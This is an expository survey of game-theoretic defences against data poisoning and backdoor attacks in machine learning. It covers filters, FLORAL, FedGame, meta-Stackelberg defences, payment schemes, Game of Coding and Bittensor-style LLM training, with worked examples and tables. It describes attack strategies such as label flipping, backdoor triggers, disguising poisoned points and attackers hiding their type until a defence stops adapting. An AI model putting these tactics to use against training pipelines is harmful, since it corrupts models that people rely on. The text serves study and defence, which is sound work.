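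Suppose a filter blocks every message that scores above a threshold. Legitimate messages have scores spread evenly from 0 to 4, and spam scores 5. A spammer gains 2 from each message that gets through and loses 1 for every point by which a disguise lowers its score. A threshold of 4 separates undisguised spam from legitimate mail perfectly, but the spammer can get through by lowering the score to 4, for a net gain of 1. With a threshold just below 3, the spammer would lose more from the disguise than they would gain from getting through, so they give up. The filter then blocks all the spam, along with a quarter of the legitimate mail.

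If letting the spam through would be worse than that, a leader should choose the lower threshold. But this threshold and the spammer's reply to it are not a Nash equilibrium, because once the spammer has given up, the learner would prefer to raise the threshold back to 4. The spammer would then start disguising spam again, so the lower threshold works only if the learner sticks to it.

### Randomising the rule

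A common defence against poisoning removes the training points farthest from the rest. If the attacker knows the cut-off, it can place its points just inside it. *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019) proves that its game between a poisoner and a defender has no equilibrium in which both sides play fixed strategies. The paper gives an algorithm that approximates the defender's equilibrium mixed strategy, in which the defender randomises its choice, and reports that this strategy was effective in an experiment.

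An invented example shows where the benefit comes from. A poisoned example far from the clean data lowers the learner's accuracy by 8 points, and a nearby one lowers it by 2. A tight filter removes the distant example but not the nearby one, and itself lowers accuracy by 4 points because it also discards genuine examples.

| Learner's loss of accuracy | Attacker places point far away | Attacker places point nearby |
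|---|---|---|
| Tight filter | 4 | 6 |
| Loose filter | 8 | 2 |

The learner's best fixed choice is the tight filter, which loses 6 points to an attacker who knows about it. If the learner instead uses the tight filter with probability ¾, both placements cause an average loss of 5, so randomising reduces the loss by one point. This holds even if the attacker knows the probability, provided the attacker doesn't know the draw. If the code uses a fixed random seed that the attacker can read, the average loss rises to 6.5, which is worse than always using the tight filter.

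Randomising helps here because the learner must choose between two separate options. It doesn't help in the simplified DSVM game, where the learner can use the average of several classifiers instead of choosing among them at random.

*Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (2024) considers data that arrive over many rounds. A fixed filter is even weaker here because the attacker can adapt in every round, so the paper looks for a Stackelberg equilibrium among trimming strategies that can change over time.

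### Training an SVM against flipped labels

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) applies the leader-follower idea to label flipping when training takes place on a single computer. Its method, FLORAL, trains an SVM, the leader, while a simulated attacker, the follower, keeps flipping labels.

Like the nodes of a DSVM, FLORAL works with the dual unknowns λ_i, one for each training example. Each λ_i is zero if its example lies outside the band, and otherwise measures how strongly that example affects the boundary's position. The method also uses a *kernel*, a formula K_ij for the similarity of two inputs x_i and x_j, which allows the boundary to be curved. Bal and colleagues use exp(−γ‖x_i − x_j‖²), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones.

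At the upper level, the learner takes the attacker's labels ỹ and minimises

½ Σ_i Σ_j ỹ_i ỹ_j K_ij λ_i λ_j − Σ_i λ_i

subject to Σ_i ỹ_i λ_i = 0 and 0 ≤ λ_i ≤ C. At the lower level, the attacker sees λ and flips the k labels whose λ_i have the largest total. The game is not zero-sum, because that total is not the learner's objective.

FLORAL's attacker chooses very different targets from the attacker in Zhang and Zhu's label-flipping game. In that game, the first label to flip was that of (2, 0), the point that the classifier got right by the widest margin. In an SVM trained on (1, 1), (2, 3) and (2, 0), that point has λ = 0 and the other two have λ = 0.4, so FLORAL's attacker would not flip its label. Bal and colleagues argue that flips far from the boundary are easy to spot, and that flipping support vectors does more damage.

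Each round has three steps:

1. The attacker ranks the examples by λ, takes the top B, and flips the labels of k of them at random. It starts from the original labels every time.
2. The learner takes a gradient step of size s, λ_i ← λ_i − s(ỹ_i Σ_j ỹ_j K_ij λ_j − 1).
3. The learner moves λ to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints.

The next table shows one round for the three points, with K_ij = x_i·x_j (an ordinary linear SVM), C = 1, k = 1, B = 2 and s = 0.05. In this round, the attacker picks (1, 1).

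| Point | True label | Label used | λ before | Gradient | λ after step 2 | λ after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1 | +1 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.31 | 0.233 |
| (2, 3) | +1 | +1 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 0.09 | 0.013 |
| (2, 0) | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3.4 | 0.17 | 0.247 |

The point (2, 0) now has the largest λ, so it becomes a candidate for the next flip. Over many rounds, the learner trains on different sets of wrong labels and depends less on any single set.

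### What the stability result covers

Bal and colleagues define an equilibrium as a λ that the update leaves unchanged, together with the attacker's labels for that λ. Each is then a best reply to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The gradient step treats the labels as fixed, whereas a Stackelberg leader would also consider how they change with λ, as the learner did when it lowered the spam threshold.

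Bal and colleagues' first lemma limits how much step 3 can magnify errors in λ and in the labels, and their second does the same for step 2. Close to the equilibrium, the attacker already chooses the equilibrium labels, so only the error in λ remains. If each round multiplies this error by a factor below 1, a run that starts close enough converges. They call this local asymptotic stability and state that it holds for a small enough step size.

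Bal and colleagues measure the error by its largest entry, and under that measure the step size s alone doesn't ensure this. For example, if three inputs have similarity 0.8 to one another, the factor in the second lemma is 1 + 0.6s, which exceeds 1 for every positive s. With ordinary Euclidean distance, fixed labels and distinct inputs, the error shrinks if s is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of K, which is 2/2.6 ≈ 0.77 here. For 500 training points the largest eigenvalue is at most 500, so any s below 0.004 meets this condition. Bal and colleagues used at most 0.0007 in their tests with 500 points.

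Two other conditions are harder to meet. The proof assumes that the attacker always flips the top k labels, but the algorithm flips a random k of the top B, so the labels keep changing even at the equilibrium. The proof also assumes there are no ties at the cut-off, but in a trained SVM every example inside the band or on the wrong side has λ = C, and flipped labels create many such examples. A separate result on convergence from any starting point also requires a clear gap between the k-th largest λ and the next.

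### How accurate FLORAL was

The main test used 500 training points from Moon, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. The table gives the final percentage accuracy on correctly labelled test data, averaged over five runs. Curie is a filter that removes suspicious points by clustering, and NN-PGD is a neural network trained to withstand small changes to its inputs.

| Labels flipped | FLORAL | Plain SVM | Curie | NN-PGD |
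|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 | 96.8 | 94.1 | 96.4 |
| 5% | 96.6 | 95.7 | 90.3 | 93.7 |
| 10% | 90.7 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 85.3 |
| 15% | 91.7 | 82.3 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| 20% | 86.5 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 85.3 |
| 25% | 76.8 | 71.7 | 69.7 | 65.5 |

FLORAL gains 9 points over the plain SVM at 15 and 20 percent, and loses almost nothing on clean data. But Bal and colleagues poisoned Moon by flipping the points farthest from a linear boundary, and they consider such flips easy to spot. They also chose the flips before training. The table therefore shows that training against one attack helps against another, but not how well FLORAL does against an attacker who responds to it.

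The gains were much smaller on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, FLORAL reached 86.4 percent accuracy, against 77.2 for the language model RoBERTa. A plain SVM trained on RoBERTa's features reached 85.8 percent, so nearly all of the improvement came from using an SVM as the final classifier.

Running FLORAL across nodes would require several changes. The matrix K compares every pair of examples, and nodes can't compute the entries for pairs split between them without sharing data. A linear DSVM avoids this because its nodes exchange only classifiers. Each node keeps its own λ, so it could rank and flip its own labels. But a real attacker might make all k flips at one node, and the learner doesn't know which, so each node would have to train against k flips. A network of V nodes would then train against V·k flips in total,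 although the attacker can make only k. After each change, the labels would also have to stay fixed for several ADMM rounds while the multipliers bring the nodes back into agreement.

### A game about backdoor triggers

When a server coordinates training, it sees every client's update before it decides how to combine them. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *FedGame*, use this to defend against backdoors. In each round, the server gives every client a *genuine score* p_i between 0 and 1:

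1. It averages all the updates equally. If some clients carry a backdoor, the resulting auxiliary model probably does too.
2. It applies an existing method to this model to reconstruct the trigger and the attacker's target class.
3. It adds the trigger to clean images of its own and runs them through client i's model. The score p_i is 1 minus the share that the model assigns to the target class.
4. It updates the real global model with an average of the clients' updates, weighted by p_i.

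If six compromised clients score 0.02 and four honest ones score 0.9, the compromised clients' combined weight falls from 60 percent to 3 percent.

The attacker chooses the trigger and the share r_i of backdoored examples at each compromised client. A larger r_i strengthens the backdoor but lowers the score p_i. The attacker estimates p_i by applying its own trigger to held-out data, then picks the r_i that maximises p_i plus a multiple of r_i. Jia and colleagues write the contest as a minimax problem in which the server picks a trigger and the attacker replies. But in an actual round, the server commits only to the scoring method in advance and reconstructs the trigger after receiving the local models.

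In the main experiments, the attacker controlled six of the ten clients. The table gives percentage results on CIFAR-10 with uneven data, where the compromised clients also enlarged their updates before sending them.

| Rule | Accuracy | Success of backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, no attack | 80.3 | 9.7 |
| Plain mean | 75.4 | 99.9 |
| Median | 79.5 | 100.0 |
| FLTrust | 75.1 | 99.8 |
| FedGame, server holds similar images | 73.9 | 11.8 |
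| FedGame, server holds traffic signs | 73.6 | 12.0 |

FedGame cut the backdoor's success almost to the level without an attack, but lowered accuracy by about 6 points. In the last row, pictures of traffic signs worked nearly as well as data like the clients' own, which partly answers the objection by Mouri and colleagues to servers that need such data.

When most clients are compromised, a server that sees only updates can't tell which clients are honest. FedGame can because it looks for a specific kind of attack, a backdoor whose trigger it can reconstruct. If six of ten clients flipped labels instead, there would be no trigger to reconstruct. The game also assumes that the attacker chooses only a trigger and a poisoning share, so its solution doesn't guarantee protection against a backdoor built to defeat the reconstruction.

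Jia and colleagues prove that the model trained under attack stays within a fixed distance of the model trained without one. The theorem requires a strongly convex loss, so it does not cover neural networks. It also assumes that the attack changes each client's share of the total weight by a factor between 1 − r and 1 + r, where r is the sum of all the r_i. When the server excludes six of ten clients, each honest client's share rises from 0.1 to 0.25, so r must be at least 1.5. The bound then allows the attack to disturb each round's update by three times the longest possible update, although two updates can differ by at most twice that length. If r is small, the assumption means that compromised clients keep almost their full weight, so the theorem's protection comes from the light poisoning rather than the scores.

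### Preparing for an attacker of unknown type

A defender may not know whether an attacker is planting a backdoor, sending false updates or doing both. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2023) models this as a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker has a hidden *type*: its aim, its method and the number of clients it controls. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) develops the same defence further. Zhu, who co-authored the DSVM game, also co-authored both papers.

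The game lasts as long as training. In every round, the defender observes the global model and uses a neural network with parameters θ to choose settings for the aggregation rule and for a clean-up step applied to the finished model. An attacker of type ξ chooses the malicious updates. J(θ, ξ) is the defender's total reward when that attacker plays its best reply, and the ordinary solution picks the θ with the highest average J over all types. But that θ stays fixed during training, even though the attacker's behaviour gradually reveals its type.

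The *meta-Stackelberg equilibrium* instead picks a θ that does well after the defender has adjusted it. The defender plays for a while, estimates the gradient of its reward and moves to

θ′ = θ + (step size) × (estimated gradient).

It chooses the starting θ to maximise its average reward with θ′, while each attacker plays its best reply to θ′.

Suppose the policy is a single number, the right value is 0 against one type and 4 against another, and the loss is half the squared distance from the right value. If the types are equally likely, the best fixed policy is 2, with a loss of 2 against either. One gradient step of size 0.75 from there moves the policy to 0.5 or 3.5, depending on the type, and cuts the loss to 0.125.

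The defender finds its starting policy in a simulation before real training begins. In each round, it samples several attack types, adapts θ to each, and trains each attacker against the adapted policy by reinforcement learning. It then moves θ in the direction that improves the adapted policies. The server needs data for the simulation, so Li and colleagues give it 100 or 200 real images drawn from the clients and use a generative model to produce more.

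The algorithm provably comes within ε of satisfying the first-order conditions for an equilibrium. The number of iterations grows as 1/ε² and the number of samples per iteration as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes about 64 times as many samples in total. When these conditions nearly hold, no small change helps either player noticeably, but the solution can still be a poor local one. The experiments also used a variant that needs less computation, which the theorem doesn't cover.

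A more basic problem is that the theorem assumes strict competition, where the attacker's reward rises exactly when the defender's falls. This assumption fits an attacker who wants to make the model worse overall, but not a backdoor attacker, because Li and colleagues define the defender's reward by the loss on clean data. In their results, one backdoor succeeded every time under plain averaging while accuracy stayed at 71 percent, the same as without an attack.

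The table shows some of these results on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients. Each cell gives accuracy and then the backdoor's success rate, both in percent. NeuroClip is a clean-up step that limits the outputs of neurons, and a distributed backdoor splits its trigger among the compromised clients.

| Attack | Plain mean | FLTrust and NeuroClip | Adaptive defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8, 10.0 | 71.0, 10.6 | 70.5, 10.0 |
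| Backdoor | 71.4, 100 | 71.0, 10.6 | 71.1, 1.4 |
| Distributed backdoor | 70.1, 78.2 | 66.2, 99.5 | 67.0, 28.4 |
| Distributed backdoor and false updates | 11.2, 18.2 | 60.3, 84.2 | 69.3, 21.4 |

The defence in the last column learned from fixed attacks, so the table shows the value of adapting but does not test the Stackelberg part. Separate runs tested that part using false updates chosen by reinforcement learning. The version trained on fixed attacks adapted slowly on handwritten digits and failed on CIFAR-10, while the version trained against adaptive attackers adapted quickly. Established backdoor defences also failed against attackers who had trained against them.

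The defence worked less well when the server didn't know the trigger, and the backdoor still succeeded nearly 50 percent of the time at the end of training. Li and colleagues lowered that rate by reconstructing triggers and client data from the updates during training. They blurred the reconstructed data to protect clients' privacy, but recovering clients' examples at all weakens one of the main reasons for using federated learning.

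An attacker could also exploit the adaptation itself. The server updates its policy only during a fixed period, such as 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, so an attacker who knows this could behave honestly, or imitate a different type, until the period ends. The game doesn't include this strategy because the simulated attackers choose their updates based on the current model and keep one type throughout.

### When to defend, and when to attack

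The games so far assume that the learner always defends itself. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) ask when defending is worthwhile. Vehicles broadcast their position and speed, and jointly train a classifier that flags falsified messages. At compromised vehicles, the attacker changes some features of a tenth of the genuine messages to extreme values typical of falsified ones, but keeps the label "benign". The model then learns to accept falsified messages with those values. The defence looks for benign-labelled messages that resemble falsified ones, and relabels or removes them before training.

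The attack succeeds at rate r_A without the defence and r_D with it. The attacker spends c_A to attack and the defender spends c_D to defend. Each cell of the table gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | −r_D − c_D, r_D − c_A | −c_D, 0 |
| Don't defend | −r_A, r_A − c_A | 0, 0 |

Sagduyu and colleagues show the success rates only in graphs, so the following numbers are illustrative. Let r_A = 0.9 and r_D = 0.1, which means that the defence prevents Δ = 0.8. The equilibrium then depends on the two costs:

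- If c_A is above 0.9, an attack never pays, and neither side acts.
- If c_A is below 0.9 and c_D is above 0.8, the attacker attacks and the defender accepts the damage.
- If c_A is below 0.1 and c_D is below 0.8, the attacker attacks and the defender defends.
- If c_A is between 0.1 and 0.9 and c_D is below 0.8, there is no equilibrium in fixed choices. An attack pays only against an undefended system, and a defence pays only against an attack.

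In the last case both sides randomise. Each must make the other indifferent between acting and not acting, so the defender defends with probability (r_A − c_A)/Δ and the attacker attacks with probability c_D/Δ. With c_A = 0.3 and c_D = 0.2, the defender defends 75 percent of the time and the attacker attacks 25 percent of the time. The attacker's average payoff is zero, and the defender's is −0.225.

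In this equilibrium, making attacks more expensive doesn't reduce them, because their frequency depends only on c_D and Δ. The defender defends less often, and its average loss stays the same. Making the defence cheaper does reduce attacks.

The defender can do better by committing first. If it announces that it will defend slightly more than 75 percent of the time, and the attacker believes it, the attacker no longer gains by attacking. The defender's only loss then comes from running the defence, and averages about 0.15 instead of 0.225. Even if it publicly commits to defending all the time, it loses only 0.2. As with the spam threshold, the promise has to be binding, because a defender who sees no attacks will be tempted to switch the defence off.

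Such a plan relies on success rates from simulations of one attack on one dataset. The next table shows how much error in r_D different plans can tolerate if the other numbers are correct.

| Share of the time the defender defends | Cost if no attack comes | An attack doesn't pay as long as r_D is below |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 0.152 | 0.11 |
| 85% | 0.170 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.200 | 0.30 |

The minimum-cost plan fails if the true r_D is 0.12 instead of 0.1. Defending all the time raises the defender's cost by 0.048 but deters the attacker even if r_D is almost three times the estimate. The defender must also guess c_A, the attacker's cost relative to the value of success. For an attacker who values success twice as much, c_A is effectively 0.15, and an attack is then worthwhile unless the defender defends at least 94 percent of the time.

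The estimate of r_D is probably too low for a capable attacker. The simulated attack writes the same extreme values into many messages, and the defence checks for both extreme values and near-identical copies. An attacker who has studied the defence could vary the values. If that raised r_D above 0.3, attacking would be worthwhile however often the defender used the defence.

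## Paying participants so that poisoning does not pay

In the vehicle game, a defender could deter the attacker by committing to defend often enough. A learner who pays for contributions can instead make honest work more profitable than an attack. This works only on participants who want something the learner can give or withhold, such as money or a good model.

A payment rule is *incentive compatible* if honest participation is each participant's best choice. It is *individually rational* if honest participants do at least as well by joining as by staying away. A rule needs both properties, because heavy fines can drive away honest participants as well as cheats.

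### When honest data are the best choice

Suppose a server checks every update. It pays R for an update that passes, and for one that fails it discards the update and takes D from the client's deposit. The check catches a bad update with probability q, but it also fails an honest one with probability e. Honest training costs the client c and producing a bad update costs c′. If a bad update gets through, the client gains B from some outside source, such as a rival's losses. The average payoffs are

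honest: (1 − e)R − eD − c

dishonest: (1 − q)(R + B) − qD − c′

so honesty is at least as good if

(q − e)(R + D) ≥ (1 − q)B + c − c′.

The next table uses invented numbers, with R = 10, c = 2 and e = 0.05.

| Client | q | c′ | B | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idler who sends random numbers | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Label flipper with nothing to gain | 0.9 | 2 | 0 | none |
| Saboteur with a crude attack | 0.9 | 2 | 50 | none |
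| Saboteur with a subtle attack | 0.5 | 2 | 50 | 46 |
| Saboteur whose attack the check can't see | 0.05 | 2 | 50 | no deposit is enough |

The label flipper does as much work as an honest client and gets paid less often, so it has no reason to attack. The crude saboteur has a reason, but the likely loss of the reward outweighs it. In the last row q equals e, so the server pays and fines the attacker as often as an honest client, and no reward or penalty makes a difference.

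The deposit can't be too large, because honest clients sometimes fail a check by mistake and lose it. With a deposit of 46, an honest client earns 5.2 per update on average. If the error rate e were 0.2 instead of 0.05, it would lose 3.2 per update and leave. Clients with unusual data would leave first, because they are the most likely to fail a check by mistake.

### A payment rule based on a loss test

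Commey, Sarpong and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning*, model each training round as a Bayesian game, in which players have private types. A client is either benevolent or malicious, and the server knows the share of malicious clients but not who they are. Each round has three steps:

1. The clients train the current model on their own data and return the results.
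2. The server computes the loss of each returned model on 200 clean examples that it keeps private.
3. If the loss is below a threshold τ = 2.5, the server pays the client 10 and includes the model in the average. Otherwise it pays nothing and discards the model.

Taking part costs every client 2 per round. An honest client profits if its updates pass more than 20 percent of the time, because R then exceeds c divided by the probability of passing. A poisoner loses money below that rate, and Commey and colleagues argue that poisoned updates almost never pass. In the notation above, D and B are zero and c′ = c, so honest participation earns more than poisoning whenever honest updates pass more often than poisoned ones.

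They tested the rule with 100 clients that held uneven shares of MNIST or of FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes. Malicious clients raised every label by one, so a 3 became a 4 and a 9 became a 0. The table gives the final accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Malicious clients | Plain mean | Krum | Payment rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30% | 95.3 | 85.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST | 40% | 87.1 | 87.2 | 97.0 |
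| MNIST | 50% | 43.5 | 81.6 | 96.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 30% | 80.7 | 73.7 | 81.9 |
| FashionMNIST | 40% | 78.6 | 69.0 | 80.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 50% | 35.4 | 0.3 | 80.7 |

Krum's 0.3 percent is far below the 10 percent that random guessing would get. Krum returns a single client's update, and it had probably picked a poisoned one, because a model that has learned the shifted labels well gets almost everything wrong. Krum isn't designed for a network in which half the clients are malicious.

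The loss test filtered out label flipping very well in these runs. But the malicious clients flipped labels in every round, whether or not the server paid them, so the runs did not test whether payment changes anyone's behaviour.

The payment figures are also hard to interpret. For MNIST with 50 malicious clients, Commey and colleagues report 31,200 as the server's total spending. Fifty honest clients can earn at most 20,000 in 40 rounds, so if the server did spend 31,200, at least 11,200 went to attackers. But 31,200 is also about the average honest profit, 7.79, multiplied by 100 clients and 40 rounds, so the total may count every client as honest.

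A bigger problem is that the rule pays clients for doing nothing. A client can send back the model it has just received, which passes the test once the global model is even moderately accurate, and earn 10 instead of 8. The proof leaves this case out because it assigns every client the same cost. If the loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for such classifiers, even a model that gives all ten classes equal probability passes, with a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

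A malicious client could also stay under the loss threshold of 2.5 by flipping only some of its labels, or by planting a backdoor that hardly changes the loss on clean data. Commey and colleagues leave backdoors to future work.

*CoSIFL* (Xie, Zhang and Yin, 2025) also uses the clients as inspectors. Each client tests the global model on a few private examples, compares it with its own local model, and raises an alarm if the global model looks poisoned. The server then divides a prize among the clients according to how much data they contributed and how reliable their alarms were. This uses test data the server doesn't have, but malicious clients can raise alarms too, so the server still needs a way to tell which alarms to trust.

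### Clients with other reasons to do harm

Commey and colleagues describe malicious clients as wanting to degrade the model, but the payoff in their game is only the payment minus the cost. Their proof therefore does not cover a client who wants to damage the model, for whom B is positive.

Payment can still deter such a client if B is small enough. With R = 10, q = 0.9, e = 0.05 and no deposit, attacking costs the client 8.5 in lost rewards on average and brings in 0.1 × B, so the client prefers honesty as long as B is below 85. B may well be higher for a firm that stands to win a large contract if a rival's model fails, and the server can't observe B. Only the filter protects the model against clients whose B is above 85.

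### Competitors who share a model

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, put the outside gain into the game explicitly. Their players are N firms that train together but compete for customers, so each wants a good model for itself and bad ones for the others. In the simplest version, the firms estimate a mean from their own samples, and firm i's reward is

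(average squared error of the other firms) − λ_i × (its own squared error),

where λ_i measures how much the firm cares about its own accuracy.

Each firm is supposed to send its sample mean to the server, which returns the average of the messages. Suppose a firm adds random noise with an average squared length of α² to its message. This raises each rival's squared error by α²/N² if they rely on the average. The cheating firm knows what it added and can subtract the effect, so its own estimate is as accurate as before. Adding more noise always benefits the cheating firm, and Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no equilibrium in which all manipulations stay finite.

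Their remedy is a penalty. Each firm pays C times the squared distance between its message and the average message, and the server divides the payment equally among the other firms. We can work out how large C has to be:

1. The noise moves the firm's message away from the average by (N − 1)/N of its length, so the firm pays an extra Cα²(N − 1)²/N².
2. The noise also moves the average away from the rivals' messages. They pay more too, and the firm's share of those payments is Cα²/N².
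3. The firm's reward from its rivals' errors rises by α²/N².

The noise therefore costs more than it gains if

C > 1/((N − 1)² − 1).

Dorner and colleagues prove that, under this condition, it is a Nash equilibrium for every firm to be honest. For ten firms, C must exceed 1/80. If C = 0.02 and α² = 100, the cheating firm gains 1 and pays a net 1.6. With two firms, no value of C works, because both are always equally far from the average and their payments cancel out. An honest firm also benefits from joining if N is above 2 and λ_i exceeds N/(N − 1)², which is about 0.12 for ten firms.

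The theorem allows firms to shift their messages in a chosen direction as well as add noise, so it covers a firm that computes its mean from corrupted samples. But C depends on how much the firms value their rivals' errors. If one firm values them ten times as much as the formula assumes, C has to be ten times as large to deter it.

Honest clients pay nothing on average if they don't know in advance whose data will be unusual. In the earlier example of five honest clients who report 0, 0, 0, 5 and 5, each client with a 5 pays 3.75C and each with a 0 receives 2.5C. A hospital that knows its patients are unusual would expect to pay every time, and could pay less by reporting a number closer to the average. The theorem rules out this case by assuming that clients know nothing about the true mean beyond their own samples.

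Dorner and colleagues also propose a version without money, in which the server returns a noisier average to a firm whose message was farther from the others, so a cheat gets a worse estimate. The original theorem about this version was wrong, and they discovered the mistake while using a language model to formalise the paper's results in Lean, a proof checker. A firm that relies entirely on its own data can send unlimited noise without hurting its own estimate, because it doesn't use the server's reply. The corrected theorem limits how much weight a firm may give to its own data, which excludes a saboteur with no use for the shared model.

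For training over many rounds, Dorner and colleagues apply the same penalty to each gradient. If the loss is smooth and strongly convex, a large enough penalty keeps every firm's best choice of noise below any chosen level, whatever the other firms do. This theorem covers only zero-mean random noise at levels that firms fix in advance. Unlike the result for means, it doesn't cover data poisoning, because flipped labels push the gradient in a consistent direction.

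They tested the penalty on a neural network that reads handwritten characters, with a third of the writers adding noise to their gradients. Noise of size 9 raised the final loss by 0.042, and a penalty weight of 0.00005 was enough to make it unprofitable. Even at four times that weight, 90 percent of writers paid less than 0.006 on average when everyone was honest. On a task with Twitter messages, the penalty had to be larger because noise of only size 5 raised the loss by 0.079.

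### Useful answers from a dishonest majority

These penalties compare each message with the average, which only makes sense if most participants are honest. An open network that pays for work can't count on that, because one person can register many nodes. Requiring a cryptographic proof of every computation would solve this in principle, but a single server can typically prove computations of only about 100 million logic gates, far fewer than modern training needs. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding*, instead use the fact that a dishonest node earns nothing if the network rejects its answer. The idea comes from an earlier paper on two nodes, *Game of Coding* (2024).

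A data collector wants to know a number u that it can't compute itself, so it asks several nodes. Honest nodes report u with an error of at most Δ, for instance from rounding, while the adversary's nodes can report anything. The collector accepts the reports if the largest and smallest differ by at most ηΔ, and uses the midpoint of those two as its estimate of u. It has to commit to η before the nodes report, typically in public code on a blockchain, so this is a Stackelberg game with the collector as leader.

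Suppose there is one honest node and one adversarial node, Δ = 1, and the honest error is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Two honest reports can differ by 2, so a cautious collector might set η = 2. If the adversary reports u + 2, the collector accepts only when the honest error is positive, which happens half the time, and the midpoint is then 1 to 1.5 too high.

In general, the adversary adds or subtracts some z with equal probability. A larger z increases the error but makes acceptance less likely. In one of Akbari Nodehi and colleagues' examples, the adversary's payoff is ln(mean squared error) + ¾ ln(chance of acceptance), and the collector's is 25 × (chance of acceptance) − (mean squared error). The table shows several choices, with the adversary's best reply to each threshold in bold.

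| η | z | Chance of acceptance | Mean squared error if accepted | Adversary's payoff | Collector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0.33 | −1.10 | 24.7 |
| 2 | **2.26** | 37% | 2.10 | 0.00 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 20% | 2.89 | −0.14 | 2.1 |
| 6.75 | 5.75 | 100% | 8.35 | 2.12 | 16.7 |
| 6.75 | **6.14** | 81% | 10.07 | 2.15 | 10.1 |
| 6.75 | 6.75 | 50% | 13.16 | 2.06 | −0.7 |

The adversary responds to the strict threshold with reports that the collector usually has to reject. If the collector instead commits to η = 6.75, the best threshold in this example, it gets an answer four times out of five. That answer is typically off by about 3, while the honest node alone is never off by more than 1. An error of 3 hardly matters if u could be anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000, and the framework assumes that the range of u is much larger than Δ.

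Extra nodes don't help the adversary. Suppose the honest node reports u exactly and the adversary reports u + 6, so the midpoint is u + 3. Ten more reports of u + 6 don't move the midpoint. An extra report of u − 0.5 widens the range to 6.5, which the collector still accepts, but moves the midpoint to u + 2.75, closer to the true value, u.

The result depends on the adversary wanting the collector to accept its reports. In the example, the term ¾ ln(chance of acceptance) falls without limit as the chance approaches zero, so the adversary would do almost anything to avoid complete rejection. In another example from Akbari Nodehi and colleagues, the term is ¼ ln(chance of acceptance + 0.3) and the collector cares less about acceptance. The adversary can then tolerate complete rejection, and at equilibrium the collector accepts nothing. An adversary that only wants to stop the computation can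 always do so.

At least one node must also be honest, or the adversary's nodes can agree on a false value. The collector also needs to know the adversary's payoff to choose η. It can instead learn a good threshold by trying several and watching how often it accepts, but only if the adversary responds to each round separately. Whether an adversary who plans ahead could mislead this procedure is an open question. Surprisingly, adding honest nodes can leave the collector worse off, because the adversary adjusts its reports in response.

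*Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and colleagues, 2026) extends the two-node game to vectors such as gradients. The collector accepts and averages the two reports if the distance between them is at most a threshold, ηΔ. The adversary's best response is to add a vector in a random direction, with a length that is either fixed or chosen at random from two values. The search for the equilibrium then involves only two numbers, the threshold and the probability of acceptance. According to *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (2026), a framework called VISTA extends the game to training over many rounds.

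In all these games, the nodes repeat the same computation, so honest answers nearly agree. In federated learning, Δ would have to be large enough to cover the differences between honest gradients, and the adversary could use the extra room. The check also compares only results, so if the examples the collector hands out are poisoned, honest nodes will agree on the wrong gradient.

### How open networks pay for training

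Some networks already pay strangers to train language models. One of the largest is Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in its own token to contribute machine learning models and evaluate those of others. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) put the token's market value at about $2.12 billion. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a payment scheme that the company Templar runs on Bittensor. Anyone can register a node, train the shared model and submit an update.

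Nodes called validators score the updates. The main score is the drop in loss that an update causes:

score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D),

where θ is the current model, Δ is here the node's update, β is a small step size and D is a random sample of training text. These scores vary a lot between rounds, so the validator compares only a few nodes at a time and uses a rating system, like those for ranking players in games, to combine the results.

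A node could earn a good rating by copying someone else's update. To prevent this, the scheme assigns each node its own text every round and checks whether the node's update lowers the loss more on that text than on random text. The validator keeps a running average μ, counting +1 for each pass and −1 for each fail. If an honest node passes 80 percent of the time, its μ approaches 0.6, while a copier passes about half the time and its μ stays near zero. The validator also multiplies μ by 0.75 if a node's update is late or badly formatted, or if its model is out of sync with the others.

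The node's final score is μ times its rating. The scheme subtracts the lowest score from each node's score and pays the node in proportion to the square of the difference. Squaring discourages people from splitting their hardware among many nodes. For example, one node that scores 10 above the minimum has a payment weight of 100, while ten nodes that each score 1 above it have a combined weight of 10. The scheme then averages the updates of the 15 highest-scoring nodes equally, after scaling each update to the same length so that no single update can dominate the average.

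In 2025, Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. It scored 51.0 percent on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the same as a model they trained conventionally for comparison. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) scaled the approach up to 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, each expected to have eight high-end graphics processors. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted updates in a round and the validator selected 16.9. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text.

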